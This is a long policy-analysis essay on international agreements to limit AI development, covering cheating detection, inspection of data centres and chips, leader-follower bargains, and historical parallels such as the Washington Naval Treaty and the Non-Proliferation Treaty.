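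In later theory, cartels generally do best with a severe punishment that only strong evidence can trigger. The economist David Pearce explains why in a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). A milder punishment has to start on weaker evidence to deter cheating equally well, and weaker evidence is worse at distinguishing honest members from cheats. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because a race started by a false alarm could end in catastrophe.

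An obvious safeguard is a less drastic step between the alarm and the race. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. A wrongly accused state could do the same to clear its name, and would have more reason to agree than a cheater. But the inspections would use up part of the response window, so this works only if the window is long enough.

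*Test-then-Punish* treats the evidence of cheating more carefully. Players repeatedly test whether their rivals' behaviour fits the agreed pattern, and they begin permanent punishment once the test rejects that hypothesis. An ordinary test with a 5 per cent error rate, repeated every year, has a 64 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 20 years. The study's first method, an "anytime-valid" test, caps the chance of ever punishing an honest player, however long the game lasts. The cap applies to the whole group, so each player's test must require stronger evidence as more players join. The expected time to detect significant cheating is still finite, and players can ignore departures too small to benefit the cheater much.

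But the guarantee covers only cheaters who behave the same way throughout. It doesn't cover a government that complies for five years and then breaks out, which is the kind of cheater that worries negotiators most. The second method deals with changing behaviour by testing each block of rounds separately, so an old record of honesty doesn't offset later cheating, but this removes the cap on false punishment. Both methods require players to know what honest behaviour looks like statistically, which is plausible for the power use of a declared data centre but much less so for a country's whole research effort.

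### Inspections that reveal too much

Letting in more inspectors would make cheating easier to detect, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is what else the inspectors would learn. Money is rarely the obstacle, since inspectors cost little compared with weapons.

Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. The first state can stay closed, leaving the rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. A deal requires inspections that reveal enough to make secret arming unattractive, which they call transparency. The inspections must also reveal so little about the state's other weaknesses that the rival would not rather attack or out-arm it, which they call security. No deal is possible when even the least revealing inspections that would deter cheating reveal more than the state can safely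 allow.

Without this conflict, the model predicts that the two sides will always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. If monitoring is perfect, cheating only starts the contest that would have happened with no agreement, so neither side loses anything by signing. Monitoring doesn't need to be perfect for this result to hold. The result is more optimistic than Gan's, largely because the two differ on how much restraint sets back the side watching for cheating. A government that has paused its own AI programme and needs months to restart it may be worse placed than if it had never signed, even if it detects the cheating at once.

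Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, so it might have avoided the 2003 invasion by showing inspectors everything. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. A thorough search would have covered the palaces where he lived and the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. Iraq obstructed visits to these places in particular, mainly because it feared inspectors would see how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons and planned to cheat.

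Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were. In the 1980s, the superpowers faced a similar problem over medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not reliably track. The United States first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower access, including a sensor at one missile plant that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

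Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming over two centuries. That figure covers the races in which they found the conflict between transparency and security, but it doesn't show how much of the arming that conflict caused. Still, the cases match the predictions well, and the missile talks are especially persuasive because the same two rivals reached a deal once they found a less revealing form of inspection.

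By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, AI is a mixed case. Inspection is least intrusive when the limited activity is large, slow and unlike any civilian activity, and when few other secrets are nearby. A major data centre is large, but it runs commercial and military work on the same chips and may hold the weights of the country's best models. An inspector who learned how a rival trains its models could help close the gap the agreement was meant to freeze. The leader has more to lose this way, while the follower, if it is also militarily weaker, may worry more about revealing targets.

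### Ways to check without seeing everything

One remedy is to let a neutral body inspect and report only whether a state is complying. In theory this removes the conflict entirely, but each side must believe that the body would report its rival's cheating and that its rival's spies have not infiltrated the body. The Iraq inspections make the second hard to believe.

Engineers have proposed machines that would do the same job. Aarne and Petrie describe a security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip, that, like the missile sensor, could prove narrow facts about what the chip has computed without disclosing the computation. Governments would have to trust its design, and Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. If the rivals can't agree on a common design, each bloc could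 build its own processor, and every chip could carry both and lock if their outputs differ. Using two processors might raise the added cost from about 5 per cent of the chip's price to about 10 per cent.

The factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in a thousand. That gives a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, and near certainty for a batch of 10,000. Sampling therefore works well against a state that must doctor many devices to equip a secret training cluster, but it is almost useless against one that needs only a single doctored device to smuggle out a trained model.

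The same processor could also enforce rules by refusing to run forbidden computations. This comes closer to prevention, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that if one side bypasses the restrictions, its rival is still bound by them, so the cheater gets a larger head start than under an agreement that only reports violations. The weakness of a reporting agreement is that both sides keep unrestricted chips and can start an all-out race within days of its collapse. Governments that fear undiscovered software flaws may prefer an agreement that reports cheating to one that relies on the processor to block it.

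These processors are still a proposal. Existing commercial security chips could serve as a stopgap, but Aarne and Petrie think most would not withstand a determined government. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mostly on older methods.

### What inspectors could see in 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to check what declared chips are doing, track new chips from the factory, and find undeclared chips.

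They consider monitoring declared sites feasible. Inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic from outside the chips, and rerun parts of a training run to check that the results match the declaration. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the site switched off. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

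Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first in the search for undeclared sites, which gets less attention in the proposals than declared sites do. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has located the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of them. Its survey covered only large sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

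Satellites can help detect computing sites above a certain size. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the coolers resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Power records are also inconclusive, since a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill could draw the same steady 10 megawatts.

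Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that observers can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, but cannot rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state is hiding them. The 10,000 figure is based on a single public study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better. The review also does not cover consumer graphics chips, the legal obstacles to inspection, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

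What a hidden site of this size could do depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Proposals that name a cap on a single training run set it between 10^24 and 10^27 computing operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would pass the lowest cap in three days and a cap of 10^25 in a month, but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. A million chips would reach 10^27 in a month.

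The size of the site therefore affects both the yearly chance of detection and the number of years in which detection can happen. At the 17 per cent yearly chance that the worked division requires, a 10,000-chip site has roughly a one-in-four chance of staying hidden for eight years and a 98 per cent chance of staying hidden for a month. The actual yearly chance can't be determined from the satellite or chip-ownership figures. Negotiators would need that number most, but the secret services that might be able to estimate it have reasons to keep it secret.

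Better algorithms make cheating harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that, as researchers learn to get the same capability from less computing, any fixed cap becomes too generous and inspectors have to look for smaller sites. If the computing needed for a dangerous system fell from 10^27 operations to 10^26, the 10,000-chip site would finish in under ten months instead of eight years, and its chance of being caught before finishing would drop from about 76 to 13 per cent. Or the cheater could still take eight years but use only 1,000 chips, which a satellite would probably miss.

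The research behind such gains is harder to observe than the chips. Testing a new method may take only a modest cluster that the agreement allows anyway, and the result can be a few pages of code. Governments would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and records of where researchers work, and only two of the eight proposals include monitoring researchers' employment. Questioning a rival's best scientists would also expose the secrets that each side most wants to protect, so transparency and security probably conflict most here. An agreement might therefore limit computing but not research. Each side could then follow every rule that inspectors can check while its scientists make a breakout quicker and more tempting.

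## Agreements between a leader and a follower

In the worked division, the strong party's only advantage was that a race hurt it less. A real rival may also be ahead in technology, own more chips or care more about winning, and it can have any of these advantages without the others. A small state with one outstanding laboratory could lead in technology while having little computing power. RAND has modeled AI competition with separate gaps in technology, hardware and how intensively each economy uses AI, to study when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one.

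### Four ways to be unequal

These advantages can be compared using Aarne and Petrie's payoffs, in which an equal agreement is worth 1 to each party, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If victory is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.35 times a party's chance of winning. A party signs only if the deal is worth at least that much. It keeps the deal only if the deal is also worth at least as much as cheating, which starts the same race on better terms for the cheater.

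Suppose a party that cheats first raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. Each row of the table changes one thing for one party.

| | Least it will sign for | Least that keeps it honest |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Technological lead: 70 per cent chance of winning instead of 50 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Size: cheating adds 20 points instead of 10 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Stake: victory is worth 2 instead of 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
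| Cost of no deal: a race costs it an extra 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

A technological lead raises the leader's chance of winning by as much as it lowers the follower's. The follower's chance drops to 30 per cent, so a gain of 0.54 is enough for it to keep to the agreement. The leader needs 1.08, which brings the total to 1.62, the same as when the parties were level. The agreement gives them 2 to divide, so the lead changes how much each party needs but leaves just as much room for a deal, provided they can divide the gains finely enough.

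The other inequalities change how much room there is for an agreement. The size row varies only the computing power that a party could divert in secret. More of it increases the temptation to cheat but doesn't affect the disagreement point. In a long race, extra chips also improve the odds of winning, so size then has the same effect as a growing lead. A higher value on victory raises both figures and leaves a margin of only 0.11. A costlier race lowers both figures equally. A large home market has the opposite effect, because the economy loses less when talks fail and trade stops.

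The table assumes that cheating helps a follower as much as a leader. But a follower that is far behind must close the gap before it gains anything from a breakout, which is one reason Gan finds that agreements end sooner between near-equals. The stake in winning also depends on the technology. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory.

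### A deal in which the leader shares

A leader could share technology with a follower in exchange for the follower's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain and names it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

In each period of the model, two states decide whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν. It also causes an accident with probability φ, and an accident by either state costs both of them λ. A discovery is worth α a period to a state that has it alone, and α/2 to each state once both have it. Each discovery that advances the frontier has probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the contest. The winner then gets τ in every later period and the loser pays κ.

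At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the follower. The leader has already tested this knowledge, so the follower can use it without risking new accidents.

Under the proposed deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower starts research, both race from then on. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the follower gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it, and there are half as many accidents because only one state is experimenting.

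Under this deal, the leader keeps developing transformative AI rather than pausing, and the model does not include any danger from the completed system. The deal therefore reduces accidents during development but does nothing to prevent loss of control over the system once it is built. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous research.

### Gaps that are too small or too large

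A large gap may make agreement easy, since a follower with no hope of catching up has little to gain from racing, but this depends on α, the everyday value of a discovery.

In Stafford and Trager's main example, the discount factor is 0.95, research succeeds 40 per cent of the time, each frontier discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative, and a state's research causes each side expected accident losses of 0.25 a period. A follower with no hope of winning can still benefit from rediscovering what the leader knows. Each discovery brings it α/2 a period from the next period on, which is worth 9.5α today, so a period of research is worth 3.8α. That research also reduces the follower's payoff by 1.25, including its own losses from accidents. If α is below about 0.33, the follower stops doing research even though the leader shares nothing.

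If α is between about 0.33 and 0.50, a distant follower would keep researching if left alone, but a deal can stop it. The leader could withhold a discovery to keep the whole benefit, but the follower would then resume its research, which would hurt the leader more than withholding would help it. Stafford and Trager call both cases the Hopeless Laggard effect.

In their example α is 0.9, so neither case applies. The follower would never give up, and a leader far ahead would rather keep its discoveries. With τ = 1 and κ = 4, the two sides can agree on a deal only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of 1, the follower has about a 35 per cent chance of winning an open race, which is high enough that it rejects the deal. At a gap of 2, its chance is about 24 per cent, and both sides prefer the deal. At a gap of 3, its chance is about 17 per cent, and the leader is confident enough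 to stop sharing, as it is at every larger gap.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of 2, the leader gains less from sharing than it spends on one period of research, so a slightly more optimistic leader would refuse. It is also impossible to convert a gap in discoveries into months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A six-month lead could be a gap of 1, 2 or 3.

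Higher stakes can make this kind of agreement possible. If κ falls from 4 to 1, no gap allows an agreement, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share, even when the follower is only one discovery behind. A higher stake left less room for agreement in the earlier table because that agreement denied victory to both parties. This one awards victory to the leader, who will give up more to be certain of it when the stake is higher. However, a higher stake also means that the follower needs a larger gap before it will concede.

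*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds, in a related model, that a follower with little capability, or one only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. This suggests that the most dangerous followers without a deal are those that are both capable and bitterly hostile.

In the bargain that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leading firm waits for its rival to catch up. It will do this only if safety research is not too far behind the frontier. Otherwise it keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger for too long. The follower can't persuade the leader to wait by catching up slowly, because a longer wait makes the leader less willing to wait at all. A government that counts its lead as a military asset would probably be harder to persuade than these firms, which care only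 about profits.

### Why technology can succeed where cash fails

The leader could instead pay the follower to stay out and keep its technology to itself. Stafford and Trager find that in some cases only payment works. In others, the arrangement breaks down because the follower's knowledge stays the same while the leader's grows.

Suppose a follower that is ten discoveries behind would give up without being paid. Once the gap reaches ten, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this, so it will resume research at a gap of nine, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying at eight, and so on back to the start, where neither side sees any point in signing. A single large payment is no better, since the follower can take the money and continue to race.

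If the leader shares its technology, the follower never falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing is as strong in the tenth year as in the first. That threat keeps the leader sharing. Sharing has the greatest advantage over payments when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far away. If discoveries are slow, the payments might last so long that the follower is content to take them.

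The same reasoning counts against compensating the follower with access to models that the leader runs on its own computers. A follower that only uses the models learns little about building them. Once the follower has fallen far enough behind, the leader can withdraw access without fearing a race. Sharing technical knowledge protects the follower better and makes a breakout more dangerous for the leader.

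These agreements can hold even when monitoring is poor. In one extension of the model, the follower can research in secret, but openly using its discoveries or having an accident would expose it. For some parameter values, the follower has no reason to cheat even though the leader never sees its laboratories. For example, if transformative AI is many periods away, the drawbacks of secret research outweigh a small chance of winning.

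In another extension, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises a transfer at fixed intervals. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing new to transfer. The follower cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the deal ends, much as a false alarm starts a price war in a cartel. Stafford and Trager computed these results for particular cases, so the results establish that such deals are possible but not how common they would be.

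### Whether a leader would sign

Aarne and Petrie argue that a state with, say, an 80 per cent chance of winning might join an agreement based on their proposed security processors even if it had to give up its lead, given plausible payoffs.

The paper's example values do not quite support this. If victory is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.08 to the leader, while an equal agreement is worth 1. The leader would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or valued victory at less than about 1.39.

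The result depends most on the value assigned to victory. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared little for anything beyond its present position would value victory at close to 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would value it at between 2 and 10. At 2, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept equal terms only if it put the chance of catastrophe at 37.5 per cent or more. The figure of 10 per cent rests partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, a view that governments may not share.

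The follower can offer concessions instead of equal terms, as Aarne and Petrie point out. A race is worth 0.27 to a follower with a 20 per cent chance of winning, so both sides prefer an agreement to a race if it gives the leader between 1.08 and 1.73. Keeping the leader compliant takes a larger concession than getting it to sign. If cheating would raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent, the leader needs at least 1.22 to comply, so a follower that offered just enough to get it to sign would leave it with a reason to cheat.

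### What size does in trade wars and cartels

Economists have studied deals between large and small parties mostly in trade. *Do Big Countries Win Tariff Wars?* (Kennan and Riezman, 1988) models two countries exchanging two goods and shows that a country substantially bigger than its partner can do better in a tariff war than under free trade, even after the partner retaliates. A big buyer's tariff pushes down the price of what it imports, and a small partner can do little in return. Because its disagreement point is better than free trade, such a country would refuse free trade unless the partner gave it something more.

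Most trade agreements notified to the World Trade Organization come from large economies, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Kilolo (2018), in *Do big countries always win a tariff war?*, explains this by accounting for what each country needs to consume. A large country that depends on imports can lose a tariff war despite its size. For AI, the equivalent would be a leader that owns most of the world's chips but depends on other countries to make them.

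A country's size also affects how much a punishment hurts it. *International trade agreements between countries of asymmetric size* (Park, 2000) compares agreements enforced by the threat of a tariff war with agreements enforced by the threat of ending trade altogether. The harsher threat may give the small country more bargaining power. A large country that loses little from a tariff war will keep to an agreement only if it gets a large share of the gains, but it will accept terms that are better for its partner if breaking them would mean losing all trade.

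Capacity matters in a similar way among firms. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2002) argue in *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* that small firms have trouble disciplining a large one because they lack the capacity to take its customers. If a large firm's only rival can supply 40 per cent of the market, the large firm keeps the other 60 per cent however hard the rival competes. With δ = 0.7 and enough capacity to serve everyone, the large firm needs 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 of the profits to stay in the cartel. Similarly, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would hardly hurt the leader by returning to racing, so it may need a threat from outside AI, such as withholding a mineral that chipmakers use.

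Another answer is to change the terms over time. *Gradualism in Trade Agreements with Asymmetric Countries* (Bond and Park, 2002) shows that when only one country is close to cheating, the most efficient agreement starts with some trade barriers and removes them later. The country tempted to cheat stays in because its largest benefits come later. An AI agreement could likewise begin with partial restraint and promise the more tempted party larger benefits later. This would work only if that party believed the later terms would still be available.

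### Battleships at five to three

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on the total tonnage of its parties' battleships and battlecruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to a ratio of 5:5:3, and France and Italy accepted less. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American figure. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent and held out for it.

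Japan's disagreement point was weak. The American economy was several times larger, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, recognised that Japan could not win a shipbuilding race. Even so, in return for the ratio, the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, including those in the Philippines and Hong Kong. This made Japan's three-fifths more valuable in its own waters. It also made a future war there easier for Japan, so the concession increased both the reward for staying in the treaty and the temptation to break with the other powers.

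The battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936. Spies could count large warships in the shipyards, as Coe and Vaynman note, so a country that secretly exceeded the limits would have been discovered early. Japan instead left openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934.

By then Japan's stake in the treaty had changed. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, and naval officers who saw the inferior ratio as both an insult and a danger had gained the upper hand over those who accepted it. The threat of American shipbuilding, which had held the treaty together, also looked weaker, because the United States had left its fleet well below the treaty limits while Japan had built close to its own. When the United States did respond, it built more than Japan could match, and a single law in 1940 authorised it to enlarge its navy by about 70 per cent. Katō had been right that Japan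 would lose an arms race, but that prospect deters only a government that believes it will lose and cares enough about losing.

The terms of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty closely matched the parties' bargaining power at the time, but they still didn't last. The treaty's history also shows that secret violation and open withdrawal are different failures. Better inspections would not have kept Japan in, since it could leave openly by giving two years' notice. An AI treaty with a similar notice period would at least give the other side time to prepare, though two years is a very long time in AI.

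### Reactors in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager's test case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a rapid increase in the number of nuclear-armed states. About 40 countries gained the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of weapons technology. States without the bomb objected to a permanent division between themselves and the states that had it. Some of them mattered a great deal, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build weapons within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967. The final version obliges all parties to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology and requires that inspections not hamper economic development.

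Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here. Several states were close enough to a weapon to extract a concession, while most were far enough away to accept help with reactors in return for not pursuing one. This reading is plausible, but the case fits less well than it first appears. The superpowers already had the bomb, so there was no race to reach it first. Alliances also protected many states, which may have mattered more than help with reactors.

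Historians disagree about whether there was a bargain. Stafford and Trager quote Dane Swango, who argues that the United States had no commitment to reward states that renounced weapons and that it also helped some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning votes for the treaty, whatever the United States intended. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, which supports Stafford and Trager's view.

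The evidence on results is mixed. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, and that states which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to. The first finding shows the danger of offering technology in exchange for restraint, because what a state learns from reactors makes a breakout easier. The second is hard to interpret, since states that didn't want weapons had less reason to stay out of the treaty.

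Reactor technology also differs from bomb technology in ways inspectors can check. Stafford and Trager's deal requires a similar line between the AI techniques a leader shares and those the follower must not pursue, but it is much less clear where to draw that line for general-purpose models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines this problem for safety research, where cooperation can also advance capabilities or reveal sensitive information. Some safety techniques may be the least risky thing for a leader to share, but they may be worth less to a follower that wants economic growth.

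### Benefits, markets and chips

Recent proposals combine several inducements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023. Some would pool talent and money in a joint laboratory, and others would give states behind the frontier a share of AI resources and technology. Robert Trager and colleagues propose trade as the incentive. An international body would certify states that enforce safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If both the United States and China took part, most countries would lose too much trade by staying out.

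The moral case for sharing AI's benefits does not depend on bargaining power. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) warns that AI's present course risks shutting billions of people out of its benefits. But a country that cannot race has no threat that would hold a leader to its promises. In the nuclear talks, the states close to a bomb had the most leverage, and the resulting clause also benefited poorer countries.

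An agreement between the great powers might weaken the poorer countries' position. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025) observes that the United States and China now offer technology to other countries in exchange for political support, and would have less reason to do so if they settled their differences. Small states could regain some leverage by acting together. *Size Inequality, Coordination Externalities and International Trade Agreements* argues that in trade, many developing countries are too small to enforce concessions from a rich economy individually but could do so as a group.

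The most ambitious proposals add coercion. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a coalition led by the United States and China to halt work towards superintelligence worldwide. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and keep any group of more than about 16 H100-class chips in monitored sites. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for permitted uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment and would face bans on their AI services. If they pursued superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, to destroying their hardware.

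Denying chips to outsiders lowers their disagreement point, so they will accept less in return for signing. Access to the coalition's computers gives members something to lose if they cheat. Neither measure helps much between the two founders, the United States and China, because no larger coalition exists to apply it to them. They would have to hold each other to the halt using the methods described in earlier sections.

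One objection is that weaker parties will keep the terms imposed on them only while the coalition stays strong. The coalition's power comes from a handful of firms that make the best chips and the machines that print them. Exclusion gives outsiders a reason to build their own supply chain and to do more with fewer chips. The MIRI team concedes that outsiders' research could shrink the cluster they need and might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing, though it expects this to take a poorly equipped state many years. It also expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete. Nobody knows whether outsiders' research will advance faster than their chips decline, and the team warns that the later the agreement starts, the harder rogue research will be to prevent, because algorithms and hardware will have improved.

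The nuclear record partly supports both sides. Sanctions and export controls have kept the number of nuclear states small even though the knowledge has spread. They did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and accepted crippling sanctions to get a bomb. Iran threatened to withdraw to try to stop Britain, France and Germany from restoring United Nations sanctions. The treaty does allow a state to leave, but the threat did not prevent the sanctions from being restored.

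An agreement that offers the follower money or access to models can fail if the leader pulls too far ahead. In the cash-payment agreements Stafford and Trager describe, the leader stops paying once it is so strong that it no longer needs the follower's restraint. A coalition that relies on withholding chips should worry instead about others catching up.

Scher and colleagues' draft tries to deal with withdrawals in advance. A state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large chip clusters, and remains open to attack afterwards if it races for superintelligence. A weak state might have to comply, but a state strong enough to defy the coalition would have good reason to keep its chips, because giving them up would mean losing its best protection against attack.

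## How growing compute and shifting power wear an agreement down

An agreement's terms reflect how strong the parties were when they signed. If one party expects to be much stronger in a few years, its rival may decide that today's terms will be worth so little by then that it would rather fight, or race, while it still has the advantage.

### Promises that a rising party cannot make

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats this as a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a lasting settlement to a war, and neither misjudges the other. But nothing can stop the rising party from demanding more once it is stronger. The declining party therefore attacks to avoid the worse peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

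Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefit and give the rest to the winner. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning this year, but a 30 per cent chance from next year on. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year to it. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole benefit this year. From next year the rival won't accept less than the 0.56 it could get by fighting, which leaves the declining state with 0.44. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, one year of 1 followed by 0.44 for ever is worth about the same as a steady 0.50, so the declining state fights. A permanent split of 0.65 and 0.35 would be better for both, since the war is worth only 0.24 to the rising state, but the rising state would abandon that split within a year.

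If the declining state were less patient, with δ below about 0.79, it would take this year's benefit and accept what came later, and this war would not happen.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could have won by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 1 − 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.20. The rising state's payoff from war jumps from 0.24 to 0.56, an increase of 0.26 after discounting the later figure, which exceeds the surplus. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the same shift came in four yearly steps of ten percentage points, the declining state could keep the whole benefit until the shift was complete. That would be worth about 0.63 a year to it, so it would stay at peace.

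German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia was growing too strong. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon doubts that the German leaders' fear caused the First World War by itself, though it probably made them more willing to risk war.

For AI, the forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes the extreme case. A country that built superintelligence first might gain such an advantage that no earlier treaty could restrain it. Its rivals would therefore have reason to attack before that happened, even if they would gladly accept a share of the benefits from a country they could trust. They might also race harder, a less drastic way to act before power shifts.

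Concessions can cause the same trouble if they make the recipient stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it thought he would use them to press for more. Fearon showed that a series of small concessions need not lead to war, because each one changes the recipient's chance of winning a war only slightly. Powell adds that if war destroys a fifth of the benefit, a single concession makes fighting certain between patient states only if it shifts that chance by at least 25 percentage points. A leader that shares chips or technical knowledge would therefore do better to hand them over in small instalments.

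### A longer future in the laboratory

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested whether a longer future makes people more likely to fight when power is about to shift. He paired 72 students, and in each round one student in each pair proposed how to divide one unit, worth a dollar. If the other rejected the offer, both lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them that unit and every later one. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent after that. For half the students, the game had a 30 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted about 1.4 rounds on average. For the rest, the chance was 70 per cent and the average was about 3.3 rounds.

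With the longer future, rejecting the first offer is worth 2.13 to the responder. Accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if the proposer gives up the whole first unit, because later offers will be poor. With the shorter future, an offer of 0.73 is worth as much to the responder as a fight. In theory, then, responders should reject every first offer in the long-future group and none in the short-future group.

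The students played the full set of pairings twice. In the second run, responders rejected 63 per cent of first offers when the future was long and 51 per cent when it was short. That difference is statistically weak, and there was none in the first run. However, many proposers in the short-future group offered less than 0.73, so responders had good reason to refuse. Among second-run offers of at least 0.7, responders rejected 61 per cent when the future was long and 35 per cent when it was short, a much clearer difference. The results support the predicted direction, but people were far less consistent than the theory predicts.

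*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) also finds that the commitment problem sharply increases conflict in the laboratory. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) used a simpler two-stage game in which power shifted between stages. Players fought less when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could bind itself to its second offer, when they could exchange messages, and when the same two people played the game repeatedly.

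The last result is compatible with Tingley's because the two experiments lengthen the future in different ways. Tingley adds rounds after a single shift in power, which makes the shift more harmful to the side that loses power. Abbink and colleagues have the same pair face the whole problem again, so players can benefit from a reputation for generosity. Two powers that expect only one transition to superintelligence are in a situation closer to that of Tingley's students.

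### Why the same gap leaves less time

Gan shows that the balance of power can shift even during a pause meant to preserve it, because a pause on training better AI models doesn't stop chips from accumulating.

In his example, the follower is six months behind when both sides stop. If it cheated from the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. It would take that long because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower has to rely more and more on its own research.

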